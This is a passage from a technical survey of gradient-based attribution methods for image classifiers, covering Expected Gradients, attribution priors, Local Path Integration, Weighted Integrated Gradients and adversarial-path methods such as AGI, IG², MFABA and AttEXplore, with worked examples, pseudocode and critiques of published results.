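EG has random error instead. Suppose the training values for the toy function $\min(x, 1)$ are spread evenly from 0 to 2, so the average output is 0.75. At $x = 2$ the output is 1, so the exact EG score is $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$. A single draw gives 0 if the sampled point falls on the flat part of the function and a value between 1 and 2 if it falls on the slope. The standard deviation of a draw is about 0.6, so the typical error is 0.08 after 50 draws and 0.04 after 200.

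Erion and colleagues checked convergence on a synthetic dataset with 60 features, where the scores settled after 100 to 200 draws. For their image maps, they used 100 draws on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and 200 on ImageNet. They don't report a convergence check for the photographs, whose scores may need more draws to settle.

### What a score means

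Completeness now involves the whole training set:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{EG}_i(x) = S_c(x) - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[S_c(x')\big]$$

EG compares a classifier's output on an image with its average output on the training images. For a linear classifier, this is the same as a comparison with the average training image, a brownish blur. For a deep network, the average output can differ a good deal from the output on that blur.

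Under EG, a negative score therefore means that the input lowers the output relative to its typical value. In the toy example, an input of 0.5 scores 0.5 against a reference of 0, because it raises the output from 0 to 0.5. Under EG it scores −0.25, because the output of 0.5 is lower than the typical output of 0.75.

ImageNet has a thousand classes of roughly equal size, so the average probability of any one class is about 0.001. The EG scores for a confident prediction therefore sum to nearly the whole predicted probability, which satisfies the first of two conditions that Sundararajan and colleagues set for a reference. EG does not apply their second condition, that the reference should carry no signal. On CIFAR-10, the average probability is about 0.1, and one reference in ten shows an object of the same class as the input.

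The rule for dividing the total among the pixels comes from economics. Aumann and Shapley's method divides a firm's costs among its products. It charges each product its average marginal cost as the firm scales up all production in proportion, from zero to the actual quantities. IG applies this rule to pixels, with the reference in place of zero production, and EG averages the result over many references.

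SHAP, a widely used family of attribution methods, is based on the older Shapley value. The Shapley value switches features from their reference values to their input values one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each feature with the average change it causes. The SHAP software package includes GradientExplainer, which computes EG. For a linear classifier, EG and the Shapley value agree if they use the same references. They differ when features interact, as in the earlier $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example, where IG credits only the smaller input and the Shapley value credits both equally. GradientExplainer's output on a deep image classifier is therefore at best an approximation to SHAP values, and a good one only if the network is almost linear between the references and the input.

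### One draw per image during training

Erion and colleagues built EG to serve an attribution prior, a penalty on a network's attributions that the training procedure adds to the classification error. The idea is that if people can spot a fault in a model's explanations, they can also train the model to avoid it. With weights $\theta$, classification error $L$, attributions $\Phi$ and a penalty $\Omega$, training looks for

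$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta) + \lambda\,\Omega\big(\Phi(\theta)\big)$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Earlier researchers had penalised plain gradients, which miss saturated features, and also IG, which is slow. In one earlier experiment that Erion's group cites, IG made training up to 30 times slower, even though the penalty reached only part of the network.

During training, EG needs one draw per image in each mini-batch, the small group of training images that the network processes at one step. A map from one draw would be useless to look at, but each batch brings new draws, and over a full pass through the data every training image serves as a reference. The program doesn't need to load the references separately, because it can shift the batch by one place and compare each image with its neighbour.

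For images, the penalty asks neighbouring pixels to have similar scores. If $\phi^{\ell}_{i,j}$ is the score of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$ of training image $\ell$, the penalty is the total variation of the maps:

$$\Omega = \sum_\ell \sum_{i,j} \big|\phi^{\ell}_{i+1,j} - \phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\big| + \big|\phi^{\ell}_{i,j+1} - \phi^{\ell}_{i,j}\big|$$

A network could reduce this sum by shrinking all its scores and leaving their pattern alone. The procedure therefore divides the maps by their standard deviation first:

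```
for each mini-batch of images X with labels y:
    REF  = X shifted by one place
    A    = one random number between 0 and 1 per image
    P    = REF + A * (X - REF)
    PHI  = (X - REF) * (gradient of the class score at P)
    PHI  = PHI / (standard deviation of PHI)
    loss = classification error on (X, y) + lambda * total variation of PHI
    change the weights to reduce the loss
```

Erion's group attributes the success of single draws to averaging over many training steps. That can't be the full explanation, because the penalty contains absolute values. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same exact score and their single-draw estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The penalty on the exact scores is 0, but the average penalty on the estimates is about 1.13. Training therefore also penalises the scatter between draws. Ignoring the rescaling,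 the single-draw penalty is on average at least as large as the penalty on the exact map, so reducing it still limits the roughness of the exact map, though the network may face a stricter penalty than the formula suggests.

Rieger and colleagues, who proposed a rival penalty, left EG out of a test on photographs of skin cancer because they thought it was too slow and used too much memory. Erion's group reran the test on the full network and found that training with EG was faster and used less memory than training with the rival penalty. They attribute the rival's published speed to shortcuts such as freezing most of the network, and they suspect that Rieger's group used too many references per image for EG.

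### What the penalty did to image classifiers

On CIFAR-10, Erion and colleagues trained VGG16, a convolutional network, with and without the penalty, five times each. When they added high levels of Gaussian noise to the test images, the penalised network was more than twice as accurate as the ordinary one. On clean images, the penalty lowered accuracy from 0.93 to 0.85.

The size of that loss comes from how they chose $\lambda$. They looked for the smoothest maps among networks whose accuracy stayed within 10% of the original network's. When they tightened the limit to 1%, accuracy hardly fell, but most of the robustness disappeared. The table includes their other image experiments.

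| Dataset and network | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with EG penalty | Effect on noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, 10% limit | 0.93 | 0.85 | More than double the accuracy at high noise |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16, 1% limit | 0.930 | 0.925 | Small improvement |
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.9925 | 0.9836 | Improvement |
| ImageNet, VGG16, 1 extra epoch | 0.709 | 0.699 | Not reported |
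| ImageNet, VGG16, 1.25 extra epochs | 0.709 | 0.674 | Not reported |

The main evidence for penalising EG rather than plain gradients is in the first row, where a gradient penalty chosen by the same rule did not produce the same robustness. Under the 1% limit, both penalties gave small improvements. For MNIST, the group reports in one place that the EG penalty gave more robustness than the gradient penalty and in another that the two did about equally well. The group also reports gains on gene expression data and medical records, where it used different penalties.

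On ImageNet, they fine-tuned a trained network with the penalty. EG, IG and plain gradient maps all became visibly clearer, so the penalty had evidently changed the network and not just EG's scores.

None of these experiments tests whether EG's maps are accurate. A penalty on poor attributions could also smooth a network and make it less sensitive to noise.

### The 18 benchmarks

Erion and colleagues measured accuracy with 18 benchmarks from the SHAP package. Each hides features in an order set by an attribution method's scores and records how the model's output changes. The benchmarks differ in whether they keep or remove the top features, whether they rank by positive, negative or absolute score, and how they fill in the hidden values.

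The data are synthetic tables, not images. Each example in the main dataset has 60 features, some in groups of three near-copies, and the correct answer is a linear function of the features. EG came first on 17 of the 18 benchmarks, and IG won the other by 0.920 to 0.919. Most of EG's margins were also small, such as 3.731 against 3.667. On a second dataset without the near-copies, EG won or tied on all 18.

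The reported p-value of 0.00007 is the chance of getting at least 17 heads in 18 tosses of a fair coin. The 18 benchmarks are far from independent because they all score the same attributions on the same data, so the evidence is much weaker than the p-value implies.

The linear target further weakens the evidence from these benchmarks. A network that has learned a linear function well is nearly linear itself, and on a linear model EG gives the same scores as IG with the average example as its reference. The features here average zero, so IG with the usual zero reference should give almost the same results as EG, and it did. Photograph classifiers saturate and combine pixels in complicated ways, and we can learn little from these benchmarks about how EG handles that.

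### Does EG overrate the background?

In *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, Yang and colleagues object that EG often assigns too much importance to irrelevant background. Their evidence is example maps where EG's scores extend into the area around the object. These examples don't establish that the network ignored that area. A classifier that has seen killer whales mostly at sea may well use the water, in which case high scores there are correct.

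EG still guarantees a score of zero in every draw for any pixel the network ignores completely, because that pixel's gradient is zero at every point. A background pixel can get a nonzero score only if the network responds to it somewhere between a training image and the input. But that response may have more to do with the training image than with the input.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, killer whale and dog, with logits $4a$ and $4b$, where $a$ is the strength of whale features in the centre of the image and $b$ is the strength of dog features in one corner. The input shows a whale and has an empty corner, so $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The table gives the IG scores for the probability of "killer whale".

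| Reference | Centre | Corner |
|---|---|---|
| Empty image ($a = 0$, $b = 0$) | 0.48 | 0 |
| Dog in the corner ($a = 0$, $b = 1$) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Another whale ($a = 1$, $b = 0$) | 0 | 0 |

When the dog photograph is the reference, the empty corner gets as much credit as the whale. Going from the reference to the input removes a dog from that corner, which raises the probability of "killer whale". Averaged over a training set with objects in many different places, this effect would spread credit over the whole background. The map correctly explains why the network gives the input a higher whale probability than the reference, but a reader who sees a bright patch of empty sky will probably misread it. In this example, the effect disappears if the map explains the whale logit instead, because that logit does not depend on the corner.

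Sampling noise can also give background pixels nonzero scores. Yang's group used 20 draws per image in its tests. If a pixel's exact score is zero and a single draw has a standard deviation of 1, the average of 20 draws has a standard deviation of 0.22. An absolute map makes every error positive, so such a pixel has a score of 0.18 on average.

Erion's group takes scattered background scores in the same kind of map as a hint that the classifier relies on things it shouldn't. In their CIFAR-10 examples, the smoothness penalty moved the scores towards the object, but this evidence is also a handful of pictures. The complaint is plausible, but nobody has yet separated the possible causes. Two simple checks would help. If the background scores fade with more draws, they were sampling noise, and if they fade when the map explains the logit, they came from competition between classes. Scores that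 remain after both checks are more likely to reflect something the network uses.

### Local Path Integration

Yang and colleagues respond to the problem with Local Path Integration (LPI), which uses as references only training images that the network treats similarly to the input. The theoretical motive is weak dependence, which roughly means that a map should depend on the input only through the network's local behaviour around it.

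LPI finds similar images through the network's outputs, since lists of logits are much easier to compare than photographs. It first sorts the training images into a few neighbourhoods with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups points around a chosen number of centres. It then divides each neighbourhood again, to find a small set of typical images:

```
Once per network:
    compute the logits of every training image
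    group the logits into n neighbourhoods with k-means
    in each neighbourhood:
        group the logits again into m clusters
        keep the image nearest to the centre of each cluster
        weight of that image = cluster's share of the neighbourhood

For each input x:
    find the neighbourhood that the logits of x fall into
    total = 0
    for each of its m typical images ref, with weight w:
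        a     = a random number between 0 and 1
        point = ref + a * (x - ref)
        total = total + w * (x - ref) * (gradient of S_c at point)
    return total
```

In the ImageNet tests, $m$ was 20, and $n$ was 9 for VGG-16 and 7 for ResNet-34, another convolutional network. The preparation requires a forward pass for every training image, but only once per network. After that, an LPI map takes as many gradient evaluations as an EG map with the same number of references.

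The code above follows the paper's verbal description. The paper's final printed formula applies the weights twice, because it multiplies by the density inside an average over references already drawn according to that density. If a neighbourhood has two clusters with shares of 0.75 and 0.25, applying the weights twice gives 0.5625 and 0.0625. Their ratio is then 9 to 1 instead of 3 to 1, and they sum to 0.625 instead of 1, so the scores would no longer satisfy completeness.

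These references are only loosely local. The thousand classes are split into nine neighbourhoods, so each neighbourhood holds about 110 classes on average. The one containing killer whales might also include most other animals that live in water, and perhaps boats.

Yang's group still needs its references to represent the absence of features. They argue that among enough similar images, some will differ clearly from the input at any given pixel. That is probably true of pixel values, but a feature that nearly all of those images share, such as the sea, is still present even when individual pixels differ.

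### Weighted Integrated Gradients

In *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients*, Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) keep a fixed set of references and give more weight to those that produce better maps for the image being explained. To judge a map, they hide its highest-ranked pixels until the class score falls to half. The fewer pixels this takes, the better the map identifies what the network relies on, and the more weight its reference gets.

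```
WG(x, references):
    for each reference r_k:
        map_k = IG(x, r_k)
        D_k   = number of top-ranked pixels of map_k to hide
                before S_c falls to half of S_c(x)
    w_k = (1 / D_k) / (sum of 1 / D_j over all references)
    filtered version: set w_k = 0 if w_k < 0.25 * average weight
    return sum of w_k * map_k
```

If one reference needs 1,000 hidden pixels and another needs 4,000, their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. A binary search finds each $D_k$ by halving the range of possible values at every step, which takes about 16 forward passes per reference for a 224 by 224 image. The search assumes that hiding more pixels always lowers the score, which may not hold for real networks. Its two branches also appear to be swapped in the printed algorithm, because the search hides more pixels when the score is already too low.

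Tran and colleagues compare their method with what they call Expected Gradients, but neither method in their test uses training images. Both combine the same six references: a black image, a white image, two plain images in colours taken from the input, and two images of uniform noise. The test therefore compares weighted and equal averages of the six maps these references produce. The table gives the means over seven networks. The deletion score is the average class score as the top-ranked pixels are removed, and the overlap score measures how many of the top-ranked pixels lie on the object.

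| Measure | Equal weights | Weighted | Weighted and filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.0575 | 0.0428 | 0.0423 |
| Overlap (higher is better) | 0.4071 | 0.4554 | 0.4558 |

The improvement in deletion is almost guaranteed, because the method uses its own deletion test to choose the weights. The overlap result is better evidence, because the method doesn't use the object's outline to choose them. But a map that stays on the object can score well on overlap even when it is wrong because the network relied on the background.

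Weighting took 3.45 seconds per image, compared with 0.60 seconds for equal weights. Filtering saves almost no time, because the method must compute a reference's whole map before it can reject the reference. The same rule could be applied to training images, but EG would lose its main advantage, because each training image would need its own full set of interpolation points. A map from a single gradient is too noisy to rank pixels reliably.

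### How narrower references change the comparison

LPI and Weighted Integrated Gradients both keep a form of completeness, but they subtract a different average. Under LPI, the scores sum to the input's output minus the weighted average output of its neighbours. With nine neighbourhoods, the average probability of "killer whale" among the neighbours might be 0.01 instead of 0.001, so the total barely changes, but its distribution across the pixels can change a lot. An EG map shows what makes the network classify this photograph as a killer whale when it would not classify a typical ImageNet picture that way, whereas an LPI map shows what sets the photograph apart from seals, sharks and other whales, so features common to all of them receive low scores.

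If the neighbourhoods became so narrow that every reference showed a killer whale, the map could omit the animal itself, as in the last row of the whale table, and show only how this whale differs from the others.

A cleaner background in an LPI map is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose a network recognises killer whales mainly by the sea around them. EG compares the photograph with living rooms and forests, so the water scores high, which reveals the fault. LPI compares it with other photographs taken at sea, so the water scores low. The LPI map would look better than EG's, but a person checking the network could miss its dependence on the water.

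Weighted Integrated Gradients has a related problem because it chooses new weights for every image. If the black reference has the most weight for one photograph and the white reference has the most for the next, a score of 0.1 is measured from a different starting point in each, so comparing the two maps means little.

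## How does AGI use adversarial examples as references?

Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI) makes its references from the input image, whereas Local Path Integration takes them from training images that the network treats much like the input. AGI alters the image in small steps until the network assigns it to a wrong class, scoring the pixels along the way. Pan and colleagues therefore describe AGI as a method that doesn't depend on a choice of reference.

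An adversarial example is an image altered so that the classifier predicts the wrong class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier predicts any wrong class, while a targeted attack changes the pixels to raise the probability of a class chosen beforehand. AGI runs several targeted attacks on the same image, each towards a different wrong class.

### From one classification to many comparisons

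Softmax probabilities sum to 1 for every image, so their gradients sum to zero. If $c$ is the class to be explained, then

$$\nabla p_c(x) = -\sum_{k \neq c} \nabla p_k(x)$$

A change that raises the probability of "koala" by 0.01 must lower the other probabilities by a total of 0.01. Pan and colleagues conclude that classifying a photograph as a koala amounts to telling it apart from every other class. We can then explain the classification by answering narrower questions, such as why the network chose "koala" rather than "polecat".

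For a false class $k$, AGI computes attributions with the general path integral from the first section, using $p_c$ as the class score. The path starts at the adversarial example $x'^{(k)}$ and ends at the input $x$. Because AGI keeps this form, Pan and colleagues argue that completeness carries over from IG. The attributions sum to $p_c(x) - p_c(x'^{(k)})$, which is how much the attack lowered the probability of "koala".

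Sundararajan and colleagues rejected adversarial examples as references because features of an unrelated picture would leak into the attribution map. AGI avoids this problem because its references are altered copies of the input, rather than images that represent absence. If the input shows a koala, a person would normally still see a koala in the reference, while the network classifies it as, for example, a polecat. A pixel gets a high score if altering it contributed a lot to the change of class.

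### The algorithm

AGI has one procedure for a single false class and another that adds up the results:

```
SINGLE-AGI(x, c, k, eps, m):
    scores = 0
    steps  = 0
    while the predicted class of x is not k, and steps < m:
        d      = eps * sign(gradient of p_k at x)
        scores = scores - (gradient of p_c at x) * d
        x      = x + d
        steps  = steps + 1
    return scores

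AGI(x, c, R, eps, m):
    choose R false classes at random
    return the sum of SINGLE-AGI(x, c, k, eps, m) over the chosen classes k
```

Each step needs two gradients, one of $p_k$ to decide where to move and one of $p_c$ to score the pixels. The minus sign is needed because the program moves from the input to the adversarial example, while the integral runs the other way. An attack that doesn't reach its target stops after $m$ steps. On ImageNet, Pan and colleagues set the step size to 0.05 and sampled 20 false classes. With Inception V3, they allowed at most 20 steps per class.

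In the killer whale example from the previous section, the logits are $4a$ for whale features in the centre and $4b$ for dog features in a corner. The input has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so the whale probability is 0.98. Each step of the procedure lowers $a$ by 0.05 and raises $b$ by 0.05. After ten steps the logits are equal, and after the eleventh the network predicts "dog".

| Calculation | Centre | Corner | Sum |
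|---|---|---|---|
| IG, empty image as reference | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |
| AGI, exact integral along the path | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| AGI, steps of 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.54 |

The stepwise sum falls 8% short because the program uses the gradient at the start of each step, and here the gradient grows along the path. Doubling the step size would increase the shortfall to 12%.

AGI assigns as much attribution to the empty corner as to the whale, as EG does with the dog photograph. The attack turns a whale into a dog partly by erasing whale features and partly by adding dog features, and AGI assigns attribution to both changes.

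The example that Pan and colleagues use to illustrate single-class maps is similarly ambiguous. The map comparing "koala" with "toilet tissue" highlights only the animal, while the map comparing it with "polecat" also highlights part of the tree trunk. They suggest that the network uses the trunk because koalas live in trees and polecats don't. But the trunk may also be highlighted because the attack added polecat features there. Covering the trunk and checking whether the polecat probability rises would help distinguish the two explanations.

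### Problems in the derivation

The identity for the gradients holds at a single image. It could extend along a path if every class shared that path, but AGI gives each false class its own. Each single-class map already accounts for the full drop in $p_c$ along one attack. Summing 20 maps adds up 20 of these drops, so the total can approach 20 even though no probability exceeds 1. The usual division by the number of references would correct the scale without changing the ranking of the pixels.

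The identity also doesn't support equal treatment of the false classes. With $z_k$ for the logits, the gradient of a probability is

$$\nabla p_k = p_k\Big(\nabla z_k - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Big)$$

so it shrinks in proportion to $p_k$. If the network gives "polecat" a probability of 0.04 and "toilet tissue" 0.00001, the polecat term in the identity will usually be thousands of times larger. AGI samples the two classes with equal chance and runs each attack until the prediction flips, which puts them on a roughly equal footing. Taken seriously, the identity would favour giving most of the weight to the few classes that the network nearly chose.

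This reasoning doesn't apply to logits, because their sum is not fixed. In the whale example, the logit gradients with respect to $(a, b)$ are $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, which don't cancel. The program would still run with logits, but we could no longer conclude that explaining the false classes explains the true one.

Under Pan and colleagues' definition, AGI and IG both integrate the gradient of the same class towards the same input, so both maps should have a positive total if the reference has a lower class probability. In the whale example, the totals are 0.58 and 0.48. The definition therefore also conflicts with their assumption that the AGI maps for all false classes add up to something equivalent to *minus* the IG map. The minus sign would make sense if AGI integrated the gradient of the false class, whose probability falls on the way back to the input.

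*AttEXplore* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) restates AGI with the false class's gradient used for both the steps and the scores. Each step then adds $-\varepsilon\,|\partial p_k/\partial x_i|$ to pixel $i$'s score, so no pixel can get a positive score. This differs from the published algorithm, which uses the gradient of $p_c$ for the scores.

### The steepest path and the signed path

Pan and colleagues choose a curved path because they care about distance in the features of the network's next-to-last layer, rather than in image space, where a straight line is the shortest path between two images. The logits are usually linear functions of those features, so the steepest path in feature space is a straight line. They argue that backpropagation turns that line into the corresponding curve in image space.

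The last step does not hold in general. Suppose the features are $(2x_1, x_2)$ and the class output is their sum. The steepest direction in feature space is $(1, 1)$, but the gradient with respect to the pixels is $(2, 1)$, and a step in that direction changes the features by $(4, 1)$. In a deep network, the amount of stretching also varies from image to image, so the path through feature space can bend. AGI's paths may still be good, but the claim that they are the shortest in feature space is unproven.

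AGI's derivation moves each pixel in proportion to the false class's gradient, but its algorithm keeps only the gradient's sign, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by 0.05. Pan and colleagues took this sign step from a standard attack because it crosses class boundaries more easily. It is the steepest step if one limits the largest change to any pixel, but not in the usual sense, which limits the total Euclidean distance.

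The change affects the scores as well as the route. At each step, the two versions add, up to a constant factor,

$$\text{derived:}\;\; -\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_i} \qquad\qquad \text{as run:}\;\; -\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x_i}\;\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The derived version gives a high score only to pixels that matter to both classes. In the implemented version, the size of each contribution depends only on the true class, and the false class determines whether it is positive or negative.

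With only two classes, $\partial p_k/\partial x_i$ is $-\partial p_c/\partial x_i$, so every contribution is positive. AGI then adds up absolute gradients along the path, and its signed and absolute maps are identical. With a thousand classes, a contribution is negative when a change to the pixel raises the probabilities of both $c$ and $k$ and lowers the total probability of the other classes. For example, fur shared by koalas and polecats could raise the probabilities of both.

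### What replaces the choice of reference

AGI removes the choice between black, noise and blurred references, but the user has to choose the false classes, step size, step limit and stopping rule, each of which changes the references or the path.

Pan and colleagues call a targeted adversarial example well defined because it is the closest altered image that the network assigns to the chosen class. Their algorithm moves every pixel by a fixed amount at each step and stops at the first image past the decision boundary, without searching for the closest one. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a step of 0.05 is nearly 13 of the 256 brightness levels, and 20 steps could take a pixel from black to white. If an attack reaches the step limit, its last image may still belong to the original class, but AGI still adds that attack's attribution map to the sum.

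To find out how many false classes AGI needs, Pan and colleagues averaged two scores over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One is the deletion score from the previous section. The other is the insertion score, which is the average class probability as pixels are added to a blank image in order of their attribution.

| False classes sampled | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion, Inception V3 (higher is better) | 0.408 | 0.503 | 0.532 | 0.561 |
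| Insertion, ResNet152 (higher is better) | 0.405 | 0.475 | 0.489 | 0.503 |
| Deletion, Inception V3 (lower is better) | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.048 |
| Deletion, ResNet152 (lower is better) | 0.044 | 0.052 | 0.056 | 0.060 |

They conclude that the insertion score converges, since on Inception V3 each extra class adds about 0.014 up to ten classes and about 0.003 after that. But the table can also be read as showing slow growth that hasn't levelled off, because going from 5 to 10 classes adds as much as going from 10 to 20. Each doubling adds 0.029 on Inception V3 and 0.014 on ResNet152.

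The deletion score gets slightly worse as the number of classes grows, but Pan and colleagues discount deletion scores this small because removing pixels can itself fool a network. An average over 1,000 photographs also doesn't measure how much one photograph's map changes when the program draws a different 20 of the 999 false classes. The koala example suggests that this change could be visible.

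The AGI paper tests the curved path by keeping the adversarial examples but connecting them to the input with straight lines, as IG does. The high attribution scores then scatter across the image, much as they do in IG maps with a black reference, and the paper concludes that an unsuitable path causes the scattering. The comparison is useful because only the path changes, but the evidence consists of example maps without quantitative measurements.

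The signed steps may account for part of the result. On a straight line, a pixel's score has the difference between the input and the reference as a factor. If an attack takes four steps and the gradient at some pixel changes sign at random, the pixel has a 3/8 probability of ending where it started, which makes its score zero. On the curve, each step adds a contribution to the same pixel's score. A straight line to a reference made without signed steps might give less scattered scores.

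Moving every pixel also helps AGI with dark objects. Pan and colleagues show an elephant in shadow that AGI highlights but IG with a black reference largely misses. A program that keeps pixels within their valid range would limit this advantage, since a black pixel can only get brighter. If a step of the attack would darken it, the pixel doesn't change and that step adds nothing to its score.

The published maps look cleaner than the raw scores because Pan and colleagues clip the scores before plotting, raising the lowest 80% to the 80th percentile and lowering the highest 1% to the 99th. The lowest-scoring 80% of pixels, normally including all the negative ones, then look the same. They clip every method's maps this way, so the comparison is fair, but the maps don't show how AGI's negative scores are distributed.

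### Steering the attack with a photograph

Zhuo and Ge (2024), in *IG²*, also build the path and the reference from the network, but they aim at a photograph instead of a class label. The user supplies a photograph $x^r$ from another class. The program then alters the input until its features $h(x)$ in the next-to-last layer resemble those of $x^r$. The altered image at the end serves as the reference, and the score of pixel $i$ is

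$$\sum_{\text{steps}} \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\partial\,\|h(x)-h(x^r)\|}{\partial x_i}\cdot\frac{\eta}{W}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $W$ is the length of the feature-distance gradient. Pixels with large gradients move further, as in AGI's derivation and unlike in its program. The result is again a product of two gradients.

Zhuo and Ge describe IG2 as the first path method in which both the path and the reference depend on the model. AGI already had both properties in 2021, but they do not cite it. They consider adversarial examples in general too unlike real images to make good references. However, they create their own reference with a very similar procedure, and matching a photograph's features does not guarantee that the altered image looks like a photograph.

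Their ablation measures the effects of the reference and the path separately, using semiconductor wafer maps in which experts outlined the defects. The overlap score below measures agreement with those outlines, and the insertion score works much as it does for AGI.

| Path | Reference | Overlap | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Black image | 0.732 | 0.829 |
| Straight line | Training images | 0.810 | 0.777 |
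| Straight line | IG2's altered image | 0.845 | 0.842 |
| IG2's path | IG2's altered image | 0.849 | 0.898 |

Nearly all of the gain in overlap comes from the reference, and most of the gain in insertion comes from the path. That gives some support to Pan's emphasis on the path, though wafer maps are much simpler than photographs.

IG2 still depends on which images are chosen, and Zhuo and Ge recommend averaging over about ten. They also compared photographs from the network's other top predicted classes with photographs from random classes. The top predicted classes gave better overlap when the ImageNet picture contained a distracting second object (0.905 against 0.864), but random classes did better when the object stood alone (0.781 against 0.755). AGI's random sampling probably involves the same trade-off. Pan and colleagues suggested choosing classes by their meaning but did not try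 it.

### Following falling confidence

*Self-guided Integrated Gradient Method for Attribution* uses neither a rival class nor a reference photograph. At each step, the program makes two copies of the image, adds a random pattern of positive and negative values to one, and subtracts the same pattern from the other. It compares the network's confidence in the two copies, then moves the image along the pattern in the direction that lowers the confidence. It repeats this until the confidence is below 1%. Averaging the maps from seven such paths reduces the effect of chance.

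The user no longer picks a class to compare the image with, but each path still ends at an image that the network assigns to a different class. In one example, paths from a photograph of a goldfish ended at images that the network classified as a loggerhead turtle, a tiger shark or a hammerhead. The map therefore combines several randomly selected comparisons.

The scores do not come from the usual path integral. With $g_{s,i}$ for the gradient of pixel $i$ at step $s$, the score is

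$$\sum_s \frac{p_c(x_{s-1}) - p_c(x_s)}{\sum_j g_{s,j}}\; g_{s,i}$$

The fraction rescales each gradient map so that it sums to the loss of confidence at that step, which makes the scores complete by construction. But gradients can be positive or negative, so their sum in the denominator can be close to zero. Take two pixels with gradients of 0.30 and −0.29 and a loss of 0.05. Their scores are 1.5 and −1.45. If the second gradient is −0.31 instead, the scores flip to −1.5 and 1.55. In the whale example, the two gradients cancel exactly and the formula is undefined. The rule doesn't prevent this, but the published maps look coherent, so real photographs may rarely come near this case.

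The experiments compare the method with IG and IG2 but not with AGI. They use 1,000 ImageNet photographs and measure how quickly the network's confidence recovers as the highest-ranked parts of each image reappear. The table gives the mean scores, where higher is better. IG2 has no score for the vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, because IG2 produced no meaningful maps for that network.

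| Method | ResNet50 | Inception V3 | MobileNetV2 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black reference | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| IG2 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.48 | – |
| Self-guided method | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The self-guided method clearly leads only on Inception V3. It leads by 0.01 on ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, and scores 0.01 below IG on the vision transformer. IG2 scores below plain IG on two of the three convolutional networks, whereas Zhuo and Ge reported that IG2 clearly won on Inception V3, by 0.656 to 0.476. The two groups may have used different numbers of reference photographs, but the gap is a reason to be careful with results that a method's inventors report.

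### Going to the nearest boundary

In *MFABA*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) object that a distant target class is a poor guide to the boundary of the true class. Their method uses an untargeted attack, which raises the classification error until the prediction changes to any other class, typically in 3 to 10 steps. The same gradient moves the image and scores the pixels, so each step needs one gradient instead of AGI's two.

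MFABA also averages the gradients at the two ends of each step. In the whale example, this averaging raises AGI's stepwise total from 0.54 to 0.58, which matches the exact integral to two decimal places. AGI could adopt this correction with almost no extra computation, since the gradient at the end of one step is also the gradient at the start of the next.

MFABA measures outputs after softmax because an attack can raise a class's logit while lowering its probability. For example, an attack could change the logits of classes A, B and C from 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55 to 0.50, 0.65 and 0.60. The prediction changes from C to B and C's probability falls from 0.356 to 0.338, but C's logit rises, so scores based on that logit would have the wrong total.

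In *AttEXplore*, Zhu and colleagues make a related objection, that a targeted attack may cross the boundaries of several other classes before it reaches its target. The extra steps probably don't distort AGI's scores much, because the gradient of $p_c$ shrinks in proportion to $p_c$, so steps after the true class has lost nearly all its probability add little. The labelling of the maps is a more serious problem. If "koala" loses its probability to "wombat" before the attack reaches "polecat", the map labelled "polecat" mostly shows how the network distinguishes koalas from wombats.

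AttEXplore's remedy is an untargeted attack with smoothed gradients. At each step it makes several copies of the image, adds noise, randomly strengthens or weakens their spatial frequencies, and averages the gradients. This is meant to find pixels that would still matter if the class boundary moved slightly. Zhu and colleagues justify the approach by observing that, in a linear model, setting an input to zero has the same effect as setting its weight to zero, so varying the image amounts to varying the model. That equivalence doesn't hold for deep networks in general, but the averaging may still help by evening out unstable gradients, as it does in SmoothGrad.

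These untargeted methods also largely lose the distinction between positive and negative scores. AttEXplore moves each pixel by the sign of its averaged gradient and multiplies the move by that same gradient, so each step adds the gradient's absolute value to the pixel's score. MFABA does nearly the same, except when a pixel's gradient changes sign during a step.

| Method | What moves the image | What selects the rival class | Can scores have both signs? |
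|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | Signed gradient of a false class | Random sampling of classes | Yes, with more than two classes |
| IG2 | Gradient of the feature distance to a photograph | The user's photographs | Yes |
| Self-guided method | Random patterns that lower confidence | Chance | Yes |
| MFABA | Gradient of the classification error | The attack | Rarely |
| AttEXplore | Signed gradient averaged over altered copies | The attack | No |

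Other researchers have extended this work. *Attribution for Enhanced Explanation with Transferable Adversarial eXploration* (2024) replaces AttEXplore's attack with other attacks. *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (Yavari, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2025) develops AttEXplore's use of frequencies. *Enhancing Model Interpretability with Local Attribution* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) combines targeted and untargeted attacks.

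Pan (2022), in *Interpretable Machine Learning and Applications*, observes that unstable gradients and adversarial effects often make attribution maps inconsistent. His follow-up method, Negative Flux Aggregation, surrounds the input with a closed surface instead of using a path. It samples points where the gradient is directed inwards and combines the gradients there into a map.

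## Which theoretical guarantees does each method keep?

An image of two pixels is small enough to run every method by hand. Suppose a classifier gives the image $(x_1, x_2)$ the probability

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1(1 - x_2)$$

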